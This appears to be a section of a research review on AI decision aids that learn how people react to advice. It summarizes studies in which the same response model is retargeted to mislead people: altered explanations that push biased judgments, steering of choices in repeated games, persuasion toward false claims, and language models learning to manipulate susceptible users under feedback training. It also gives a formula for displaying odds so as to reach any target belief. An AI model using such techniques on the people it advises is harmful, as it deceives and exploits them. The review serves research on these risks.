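An aid can also gain trust by agreeing with people. The rule for reliance in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* implies that a confident person will ignore a correction and then be less likely to accept help on hard cases. Under that rule, agreeing with the person is the better policy even when they are wrong.

The paper proves that a single model generally can't be best at both agreeing with people and correcting them. It proposes an adaptive ensemble of two models. One learns to reproduce people's answers on cases where they feel confident, and the other learns the right answers on cases where they don't. For each new case, the ensemble shows the more confident model's answer. The test used photographs of five everyday objects, which people usually recognize, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse.

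| | Accuracy of the AI alone | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Single AI trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People alone were right 65.1% of the time. People working with the ensemble were 6.0 points more accurate than those working with the AI trained for its own accuracy, and 4.2 points more accurate than those working with the single AI trained for the team. Some of this gain may be unrelated to trust, because the ensemble was also far more accurate by itself. The researchers had stopped training each individual model once it was about as accurate as people, and the ensemble combined the strengths of two of these models.

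The team decisions were also simulated. The researchers used 4,644 labels that people had given to 500 images to estimate people's answers and confidence, then applied their rule to predict when people would follow the aid. The ensemble switches between agreeing with people and correcting them from case to case, but the rule keeps reliance fixed, so the experiment didn't test how trust develops over repeated use.

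### Toy settings and assumed people

Critics could object that all this evidence comes from toy settings and that the most worrying results depend on people the researchers invented. This is a fair criticism of the reversed advice, where changing one assumption removes the incentive. The theorems about hidden information also show only that such incentives can arise, not how often. The criticism applies less to Chen and colleagues' trust model, because they fitted it to real people and tested the resulting policy on others. But those tests covered only the policy of starting with easy objects, and the deliberate failures happened only in simulation.

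The designers of an aid that learned from real people wouldn't need to guess how people react to advice they distrust. If people ignored such advice, an aid that reversed its advice would score badly, and further training would discourage this. If some people did the opposite of advice they distrusted, the aid could learn that too. But the data would have to distinguish these two groups. In a choice between two answers, everyone who rejects the aid's answer gives the other one, whether they are reacting against the aid or following their own judgment. Recording people's first answers, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did, would help separate the two.

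The trust models also leave out suspicion about motives. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, and in Guo and colleagues' simulations trust depends only on whether past advice was right. A person who realized that a robot was dropping bottles on purpose might stop using it altogether. Adding this reaction to the models would make manipulation less effective, but only where people were likely to notice it.

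Designers could avoid rewarding long-term trust management by scoring each decision separately, as most of the systems in the earlier sections do. The aid would then have no incentive to accept a worse decision today to change tomorrow's trust. It would also have no incentive to protect that trust, so in the example of the two X-rays it would inflate today's number.

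## Using the same response model for good and bad ends

A system that can predict people's reactions can use its predictions to help them or to exploit them. The odds example shows how little has to change between the two. The person in that example starts at 40% for A and responds only to the square root of the displayed odds (*w* = 0.5), so the aid has to display 94% to bring them to the correct 73%. A similar calculation works for any belief that someone might want the person to hold:

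displayed odds = (target odds / person's starting odds)^(1/*w*).

With 73% as the target, this gives 94% again. To leave the person at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, the aid has to halve the starting odds of 2 to 3. Squaring one half gives one quarter, or odds of 1 to 4, so the aid should display 20%. Both calculations use the same *w* with different targets. Someone who didn't know *w* and assumed that people take numbers at face value would display 33% and leave the person at 32%.

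Misleading the person into holding an arbitrary belief of 25% requires knowing their starting belief as well as *w*, whereas the starting belief cancels out of the formula when the target comes from combining the evidence correctly. But this person already leans toward B, so someone who only wanted them to choose B could display 50% without knowing *w*.

Retargeting is easiest when the response model is a separate program. Vodrahalli and colleagues froze theirs while they adjusted the display, so anyone with a copy could keep the model and replace the right answer with the wrong one in the loss. The simulator in HD-RL is also separate. HD-RL's reward rises with *q*, the predicted chance of a correct decision, so replacing *q* with 1 − *q* would reward misleading hints. An aid that has only learned to square the odds is harder to retarget, because someone would have to work out *w* from its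 behavior or retrain it.

Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles made an early version of this point in their 2010 paper *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*, which discusses persuasion profiles. A persuasion profile records the kinds of appeal that work on a particular person, such as appeals to authority. Unlike a music recommender's record of which songs someone likes, it isn't tied to a particular goal. Kaptein and Eckles warned that a system could therefore learn a profile in one setting and use it in another that the person didn't expect.

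### One response model, two sets of explanations

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested retargeting on people. Many aids explain a recommendation by scoring how far each feature of the case pushed the AI toward one answer or the other. When an AI predicts someone's income, for example, long working hours might get a large positive score. Li and Yin changed only these scores, not the AI's recommendations.

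The researchers used four tasks, each with two possible answers. The first group of participants saw scores calculated with SHAP or LIME, two standard methods, or versions in which the researchers had randomly hidden or amplified some scores. Each person made 15 decisions.

| Task | AI's accuracy | Participants in the first group | Response model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000 a year? | 76% | 78 | 74% |
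| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | 80 | 79% |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | 72 | 65% |
| Is this text toxic? | 86% | 42 | 76% |

For each task, Li and Yin trained a small neural network to predict a person's final decision from the case, the AI's recommendation and the scores. Unlike the networks in the 2022 confidence study, these had information about the content of each case. The networks' accuracy on data left out of training is modest for a choice between two answers. Li and Yin don't compare it with a simpler rule, such as assuming that people always accept the recommendation, so it is hard to tell how much the networks had learned about explanations.

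To alter an explanation, the researchers chose a target decision and started with random scores. They then adjusted the scores step by step to raise the response model's predicted probability that a person would make that decision. The scores' total still had to support the AI's recommendation. The researchers did not use the AI that had made the recommendation in this process, so even the helpful explanations did not describe its reasoning.

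For the helpful version, the target was a decision that combined the AI's recommendation with people's independent judgment, which was generally more accurate than either alone. For the harmful version, the target depended on a group:

- high income for men and low income for women
- reoffending for Black defendants and not reoffending for white defendants
- "biased" for texts that leaned Democratic and "not biased" for texts that leaned Republican
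- "toxic" for texts that targeted white people and "not toxic" for texts that targeted Black people

Suppose the AI recommends "over $50,000" for a woman. The harmful scores have to support that answer overall while leading people to reject it. Their total might be barely positive, with one large negative score for her occupation, if the response model predicts that people find this unconvincing.

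New participants then saw either standard explanations or one of the altered versions. Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing how often people made false positive and false negative judgments about the two groups. In the income task, a false positive means judging that a low earner has a high income, and a false negative means judging that a high earner has a low income.

| Task | People with standard, helpful and harmful explanations | Did helpful explanations raise accuracy? | Did harmful explanations increase unfairness? |
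|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 151, 77, 82 | Yes | Yes, in false positives |
| Reoffending | 160, 84, 92 | Yes | Yes, in false positives |
| Biased text | 119, 69, 71 | Yes | Yes, in false negatives |
| Toxic text | 173, 46, 65 | No significant difference | Weak evidence, in false positives |

Accuracy therefore improved on three of the four tasks. On toxic text, people given standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The evidence for the harmful effect is more uneven. Two kinds of mistake on four tasks gave eight comparisons, and three of them showed a statistically significant increase in unfairness at the usual 5% threshold. But three such results, each on a different task, would be unlikely if the altered explanations had no effect.

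Participants also rated the explanations for qualities such as usefulness, transparency and trust in the AI. The ratings for altered and standard explanations were mostly indistinguishable, whether the alterations were helpful or harmful. The clearest exception was toxic text, where people trusted the AI more with LIME's explanations than with the harmful ones. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people could have picked out the altered ones in a side-by-side comparison, though people rarely get such a comparison in ordinary use.

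This is the most direct evidence for the fourth step of the argument, that knowledge of people's responses doesn't depend on the goal for which a system learned it. But the experiment lacked a useful control, because Li and Yin compared their altered explanations with standard ones and not with scores that someone had distorted by hand. In the 2022 follow-up, a display with a fixed marker did about as well as the fitted curve, so a manipulator who just exaggerated the scores that favored the target might do about as well as one with a response model.

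### Steering choices and sharing money

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (PNAS, 2020), used a response model to control what people experienced over many rounds. They first trained a neural network to predict people's next choice from their earlier choices and the results. Then they trained a second program on this network, by trial and error, to bring about whatever outcome they rewarded. Finally, the second program interacted with real people.

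In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. The program was designed to make them prefer a target square, which the researchers had picked in advance. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it assigned the target square's rewards when people were likely to choose that square and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time.

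The program's success depended on training that reflected how people in particular respond. The researchers trained another version against a standard learning algorithm instead of the model of people. When they tested both versions on the model of people, that model chose the target 76% of the time with the version trained against it and 58% of the time with the other.

The second experiment tested attention. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape but not when they saw a rare one. The program could change only the order of the shapes, and it raised the average number of mistakes in 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7.

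The third experiment is the closest to Li and Yin's because it used one response model for two opposed goals. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the program. The researchers tripled the investment, and the program decided how much to pay back. Using the same response model, they trained one program to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal. The selfish program, tested on 209 people, earned significantly more than the fair one, which was tested on 155 people and left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings.

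Both programs repaid generously at first to build trust. The selfish one then cut its repayments sharply and paid back nothing in the last round, while the fair one began repaying in proportion to what people invested. An investor judging by the opening rounds could easily have mistaken one program for the other.

A model of people's choices can also help protect them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used a network with only four internal units to study tasks like Dezfouli and colleagues' first two. When a program was steering people, the network showed a change in the preferences they settled into after going unrewarded. George and colleagues propose fitting such a network to each user's records and treating an unusual change as a sign of covert steering. But they also found that people's behavior before any steering predicted how easily a program could steer them,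 with a correlation of −0.60. This prediction could help an auditor decide whom to protect or a manipulator decide whom to target.

### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Language models can influence people with arguments as well as numbers and rewards. In the experiments below, the researchers told the same model to argue for true claims in some conversations and false ones in others. Developers had not trained these models for team accuracy, so the experiments test whether a model can use its persuasive ability for both true and false claims, not whether rewarding team accuracy creates that ability.

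In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz for money while chatting with a persuader. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. In the first experiment, the persuader was either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for success. A second experiment used another language model, DeepSeek v3, and some different questions.

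| Persuader | Accuracy of people working alone | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Both language models changed accuracy by more points when they argued for wrong answers than when they argued for right ones. But people were right most of the time without help, so accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Relative to that room, arguments for right answers had the larger effect. Claude's arguments for right answers eliminated about 41% of the mistakes people would have made alone, while its arguments for wrong answers eliminated about 22% of the correct answers they would have given. For DeepSeek, the figures are 34% and 23%.

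People also became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. The share who followed Claude's arguments for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while the share who followed its arguments for right answers didn't fall significantly. Compliance dropped especially sharply after someone had confidently rejected a wrong answer that Claude argued for.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied beliefs that people find harder to check than quiz answers. Each of the 3,996 participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in participants' ratings.

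| Language model | Told to argue against the theory | Told to argue for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

Neither direction was consistently easier. With GPT-4o, the difference between arguing for and against a theory was not statistically significant in either version. Large changes toward the truth were more common, though. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After a second conversation in which they learned what had been false in the first, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

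As with the altered explanations, people didn't seem put off by being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against them (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale). But across all four experiments, people gave slightly better ratings to models that argued against the theories.

It is less clear that these language models were using a response model. Costello and colleagues attribute the models' persuasiveness mainly to the amount of apparent evidence they can present, which people can't check during a conversation. A system could produce long lists of evidence without predicting how a particular reader will react. So the experiments show that one persuasive ability can serve opposite goals, but they are weaker evidence than Li and Yin's that knowledge about people can serve opposite goals too.

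### Whether truth has an advantage

If true claims are much easier to argue for, a retargeted model will be less useful for deception than it was for helping. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that true claims had an advantage of this kind in debates between language models. Judges had to answer questions about a science fiction story they couldn't read. In a debate, two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers. In what the researchers call consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

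Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one rated most convincing by another language model, which also had no access to the story. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did.

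Khan and colleagues suggest that selecting single advisers for persuasiveness mostly made them better at defending wrong answers, because their developers' training had left them poor at this but already good at defending right ones. In a debate, the opponent can expose a bad argument. The debaters could also quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues expect that without this check, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

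Most decision aids are single advisers, so the consultancy result is the more relevant one. Later tests with people confirm that debate helps and that advice from one side often doesn't:

| | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about COVID-19 | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Claims about unfamiliar technologies | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

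The first row comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), and the second from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In the second study, people in the debate group started out less accurate, so they had more room to improve. In both studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so its good and bad effects roughly canceled out.

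Rahman and colleagues also measured these effects separately. When people started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, they changed their minds in 75% of sessions. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they changed their minds in 51%. In the quiz experiments, too, arguments for right answers changed a larger share of the answers they could change. Arguments for right answers work better here, but a system that can talk people out of half of their correct answers can still do harm.

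When the judge is another AI, debate helps less reliably. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired stronger language models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution and another criticized it. Debate improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

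Any advantage for truth may also depend on the language model's own beliefs. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for their views on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, then had them argue both sides before an AI judge. The models won more often when they argued for the views they had expressed. If this holds for factual questions and human listeners, an aid retargeted to deceive would be less persuasive on questions it can answer correctly. But the loss may not be large, because another language model that compared the arguments directly rated those against the debaters' own views as better written.

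### What a benevolent objective changes

The objective still matters. A reward for team accuracy can teach an aid to exaggerate, but not to aim for mistakes. As long as the objective stays the same, the 94% display helps the aid earn its reward, while the 20% display does not.

A reward for user approval lacks this protection, because someone can approve of an answer that misleads them. In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. The models learned to manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. The aid that has to distinguish people with *w* = 0.5 from people with *w* = 1 is also rewarded for identifying what kind of person it is dealing with,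 but only the approval reward also rewards misleading that person.

Training on debates also rewards approval, since a debater wins by convincing the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studied language models that learn from an AI judge's verdicts, concludes that debaters exploit the judge's weaknesses by default unless designers restrict them. A debater rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, so for this judge at least, arguing for the truth wasn't the easier skill to learn.

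Designers can reward team accuracy only where they can find out which decisions were correct. A hospital eventually learns which patients had pneumonia, but it may never be clear whether an assistant gave good career advice. The more general the assistant, the more of its training is likely to depend on approval, and general assistants also have the most varied experience of people.

A benevolent objective might also limit what the system can learn about how people respond to lies, but this limit is weak for displayed numbers. An aid that has shown people only honest, helpful messages has no record of lying to them, but showing 20% for A is the same as showing 80% for B, which an honest aid does whenever the evidence favors B. Someone shown 20% for A as a lie sees the same screen, so records of honest use already include people's responses to it. Those records also include people's reactions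 to the aid's mistakes.

The limit could matter more for text. An honest aid would never invent a medical study, so its records wouldn't show how doctors respond to one. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their model of people on data from ordinary or random play, and they acknowledge that its predictions could fail if the steering program pushed people into unfamiliar situations. Steering worked somewhat less well on people than on the model (70% against 76% in the game with two squares), though the participants also came from a different group. Li and Yin reduced the problem by including randomly altered explanations in their training data. Designers who test many displays to find the most helpful one would widen their data in the same way.

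A benevolent objective changes a system's disposition (what it tends to do in normal use) more than its capability (what it could do if it, or someone controlling it, had a different aim). The fair program in the investment game had no disposition to exploit people, but its model of investors was just as useful to the selfish program.

The conspiracy experiments show how far disposition can vary without much change in capability. In one, Costello and colleagues changed a few sentences of standard GPT-4o's instructions, telling it to use only accurate arguments, and left the model itself unchanged. Its arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory. In the rest, it kept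 64% of its earlier effect, partly by selecting and arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion.

GPT-5.2 went further and mostly ignored the instruction to mislead. It argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where the researchers had told it to, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points across that group. The model was clearly persuasive and clearly disposed to argue against the theories. But we can't tell from this result how well it would have argued for them if someone had removed that disposition, as the researchers had removed GPT-4o's safeguards with further training.

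A long record of honest advice from an aid trained on team accuracy is evidence about its disposition, but measuring its capability to deceive requires giving it another goal. Researchers could take one aid trained for team accuracy and another trained only for its own accuracy, reward both for misleading a simulated reader, and compare how quickly they learn. If the first learned much faster, its training would have taught it something useful for deception. Li and Yin's experiment came close to this, but they gave a new goal to a response model they had built separately, rather than to what an aid had learned from being rewarded for team accuracy.

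## How far a learned response model carries over to other tasks and people

Li and Yin's response models could help someone mislead people about incomes, reoffending and biased or toxic text, because the training data covered tasks on those subjects. To mislead people about another subject, a manipulator would need a model whose predictions carry over to it. Two of the objections to the argument are that response models are too narrow for this and specific to their task.

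Both objections apply to the systems described so far. Vodrahalli and colleagues' small networks received no information about the question. Li and Yin trained a separate network for each task, and these networks were only modestly accurate. HD-RL's simulator may have learned little more than that people follow the verdict a hint implies.

The best display can fail to carry over even when people respond in the same way. In both experiments with city photographs, people followed advice more when the displayed confidence was higher, but inflating the confidence helped only in the experiment with more accurate advice.

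"Carrying over" can mean several things. Suppose a system has learned how the doctors at one hospital respond to an aid for reading X-rays. Its predictions might also hold for:

- new X-rays
- other tasks, such as approving loans
- other people, such as doctors in another country
- other forms of advice, such as a written explanation instead of a percentage
- other goals, such as misleading the doctors

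The tests on people in the earlier sections covered some of these changes:

| Study | What changed between training and the test on people |
|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | The people, and in one test the country |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | The questions, and real people replaced the simulated listener |
| Shu and colleagues | The posts and the people |
| Li and Yin | The people, the explanations and the goal |
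| Dezfouli and colleagues | The people and, in the investment game, the goal |

None of these tests gave people a task that was missing from the training data, so they leave the second objection standing.

### New questions and new countries

A response model can carry over to new subjects when people have little besides the wording to judge by. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) examined the results of an earlier experiment with 50 people. Participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on the finished answer or look up the information themselves. The table shows how often they relied on the AI.

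| Subject | Strong certainty | Moderate certainty | Weak certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% |
| Abstract algebra | 87.0% | 59.8% | 12.0% |
| Philosophy | 89.1% | 52.7% | 6.2% |
| World religion | 83.9% | 51.0% | 6.8% |
| Law | 83.3% | 49.6% | 7.3% |

Reliance differed by at most about 10 points between subjects, but by at least 75 points between weak and strong wording. A system given only the three figures for law could predict the other twelve with an average error of 4.5 points.

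The two objections conflict, because a model with no information about the subject isn't tied to that subject. Someone could apply Vodrahalli and colleagues' networks to a new task without changing them. The predictions would probably get less accurate as people had more evidence or knowledge of their own to use. A radiologist can look at the X-ray, and the expert trivia players in Gor and colleagues' study often kept their correct answers when confident AI teammates disagreed.

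Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that training their speaker on trivia also made its answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and language models to repeat common misconceptions. The test scored the answers' truthfulness and not anyone's response to them, so the result doesn't show that the speaker had a better model of people. TruthfulQA also counts declining to answer as truthful, and training had made the speaker much more likely to say it didn't know.

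The evidence on new countries is mixed. The 2022 display, fitted to US data, also worked in the UK, but the UK may be an unusually easy test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read cards that favored one side. The researchers measured changes in belief and willingness to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Results in India differed significantly from those in the US or UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while US and UK results differed in only 5 of 14.

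These comparisons combined the experimental groups, so they don't isolate the AI's influence. People in India may have differed in their willingness to sign or donate regardless of what they had seen. But the AI's influence varied by subject. Gemini generally influenced people more than the cards did on policy and investments. On supplements, when the researchers gave it a hidden goal but no manipulative tactics, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had.

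### Three forms of advice

In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) built a single framework for predicting how people respond to several forms of AI advice. They asked 202 people to judge whether patients had diabetes, based on six facts such as age and blood glucose. One group worked alone. The others had help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, in one of three forms: an immediate recommendation with a confidence figure, a recommendation shown after people gave their own answer, or highlighting of the two facts that most influenced the AI.

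The framework starts with how people decide alone. If *x* is the list of facts about a patient and *w* is the list of weights a person puts on them, the person answers "diabetes" when the weighted total *w*·*x* is above zero. Advice changes the weights. When the AI immediately recommends "diabetes" with confidence *c*, they become

*w* + *c*·δ,

and when it recommends "no diabetes" they become *w* − *c*·δ. The entries in δ are positive for someone who tends to trust the AI and negative for someone who tends to go against it. A delayed recommendation has two versions of δ, one for when the AI agrees with the person's first answer and one for when it disagrees. For highlighting, δ is a single number that measures how far attention shifts to the highlighted facts.

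The researchers fitted δ to half of each person's 30 decisions and predicted the other half.

| Form of advice | Decisions predicted correctly | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate recommendation | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Delayed recommendation | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Highlighted facts | 71.5% | 72.8% |

The researchers learned a model of unaided judgment from the group that worked alone and reused it for the other three groups. This model allowed them to predict a new person's decisions from only a few examples. The response to advice, δ, did not carry over, because they fitted it anew for each person and each form of advice. Each person saw only one form, so we can't tell from the data whether someone who follows recommendations is also easily influenced by highlighting.

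A single ranking of people from skeptical to credulous may not capture how they respond to different kinds of AI assistance. Li and colleagues gave participants a short test of whether they think reflectively or go with their first intuition. The most reflective people responded most strongly to immediate recommendations, perhaps because they noticed how accurate the AI was. Highlighting had the largest effect on intuitive people, though the difference was statistically significant only compared with the middle group.

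### The same person on a new task

A response model could also carry over because people are consistent, so a person's behavior on one task helps predict their behavior on another. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Centaur* with 601 people and 12 tasks. The tasks involved learning which options pay best, weighing risks and delays, recognizing patterns, and sharing money or cooperating. The researchers trained a language model to predict a person's choices on one task from a description of that task and the person's record on another.

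They scored the predictions by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the choices people actually made. For people left out of training, adding the person's own record reduced the loss by 3% to 11%, depending on the type of task. Adding someone else's record reduced it by less than 4%. So people carry some tendencies from task to task, but knowing those tendencies improves predictions only modestly.

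The training carried over less well to unfamiliar tasks. The researchers also left each of the 12 tasks out of this training in turn, then compared the resulting model with one trained only on ordinary psychological experiments. The new training reduced the loss on 9 of the 12 omitted tasks, but never by more than 3%.

None of the 12 tasks involved advice. To test the second objection directly, researchers could use the same design with decision aids. They could record how people use advice on X-rays, loans and city photographs, train a response model on two of these tasks, and see how well it predicts reliance on advice in the third. They could then compare its predictions with those of a simple rule that people follow confident advice.

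### Whether there is a general credulity to learn

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are not credulous in any general way. If he is right, an AI cannot learn a general model of human credulity. He reasons that if people believed whatever they heard, liars would exploit them until they were better off not listening. He therefore expects people to have evolved ways of filtering what others tell them, which he calls open vigilance. People compare a message with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. In Mercier's account, advertising, election campaigns and even Nazi propaganda changed far fewer minds than most people assume, and people reject useful truths more often than they accept harmful falsehoods.

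*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* helps explain why people underuse advice. It argues that it makes sense to favor your own beliefs when someone contradicts them, because other people's incentives rarely match yours perfectly. Trust and good arguments can overcome this caution. *In Trust We Trust*, a philosophical paper, concludes that people usually filter testimony well enough to avoid exploitation, and that they become more vigilant when the stakes are higher. But it cites extensive evidence that people are much worse at detecting deception than they think.

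If Mercier is right, no system could learn to make anyone believe anything, but it could still learn how people judge sources and arguments. What makes a source seem competent or an argument seem sound may be much the same in medicine as in finance. For most of human history, producing a detailed argument took effort and some knowledge of the subject, while a language model can produce one for either side in seconds. Mercier also accepts that modern sources of information can mislead people's judgment, and that people readily accept false ideas that match their intuitions. A system that could predict which falsehoods feel intuitive would have learned something general about people, even if it couldn't persuade someone with good reason to disagree.

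Credulity could also be a stable trait, so that the same people are easy to mislead on every subject, and some psychologists measure it as one. *Replicability or revision?* examines a questionnaire that scores people's trust, mistrust and credulity toward what others tell them. But the questionnaire relies on people's descriptions of themselves and doesn't test which false advice they follow.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for traits that predict harmful choices after a conversation with an AI agent. Their 233 participants made hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems. Lower self-esteem predicted more harmful choices about money, while a stronger commitment to social norms predicted better choices about emotional problems. Different people may therefore be vulnerable on different subjects,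 but each participant dealt with only one, so the researchers couldn't check whether the same people were easy to mislead on both. Checking this would require giving the same people several kinds of misleading advice, preferably weeks apart.

### How much personal information adds

Experiments on personalization provide indirect evidence about whether a learned response model carries over to other people. If different people need very different arguments, giving an AI information about the individual should make it much more persuasive.

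The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with language models. The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Personalization added 0.43 points. The study tested three ways to personalize, including giving the model people's own explanations of their views and training it on their demographic details, and none added more than 1 point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, but the same instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate.

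Other results on personalized persuasion vary. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worst in both. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) asked 407 people to make a decision in a fictional setting where they had no earlier opinions. An AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation, and it was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and it didn't tailor its advice to the person's situation.

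One explanation is that the same approach works on most people. If so, a persuader may not need a detailed model of each individual, but a learned model would also be easier to reuse on strangers. Another is that people do differ, and language models are still poor at using what they know about an individual. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are consistent with both explanations.

Persuasion in these experiments may also differ from reliance on a decision aid. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the features that changed how persuasive the assistant was had no detectable effect on whether people relied on it. A displayed percentage can't include facts or arguments, so the differences that Li and Steyvers found in how people read numbers could matter more.

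### What language models know before the reward

Language models complicate the argument because they learn from huge amounts of text by and about people before any training for team accuracy. An aid built on one could start with a broad model of people, even if its later training is narrow.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tested how broad such a model could be. They trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, to predict people's choices in 160 psychological experiments. The data covered more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. The resulting model, Centaur, keeps Llama's original weights unchanged and adds new ones equal to 0.15% of their number.

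The table converts the researchers' scores into the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made.

| Test | Llama before training | Specialized psychological models | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 56% | 57% | 64% |
| Familiar experiment with a new story | 53% | 54% | 60% |
| Three options, a number absent from training | 54% | 38% | 66% |
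| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 15% | No comparison | 19% |

Before the extra training, Llama was already about as good as models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The extra training then helped even on a subject it hadn't covered. No response model for decision aids has been shown to transfer nearly as widely.

But Llama and Centaur were also given each person's earlier choices in the same experiment, so part of their success may come from continuing a pattern. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without explaining the thinking behind it, and that the same method would probably fit any data with regular patterns. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) asks how much of Centaur's result reflects features of the particular dataset. A manipulator doesn't need an explanation if the predictions are right. The objection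 matters more for falsehoods unlike anything in the training data, because familiar patterns might not hold for them.

Language models can also predict how people respond to messages. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. GPT-4 had no special training on people's responses, but its simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones (1 would be perfect) and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. However, it tended to exaggerate the size of the effects.

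GPT-4 was better at predicting average responses than at predicting who would respond differently. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that correlations between its predictions and the actual results were low for differences between demographic groups and for experiments outside surveys. *The AI interviewer* describes a separate attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

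Detailed personal information may help a response model carry over to other tasks and people. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports on simulations based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

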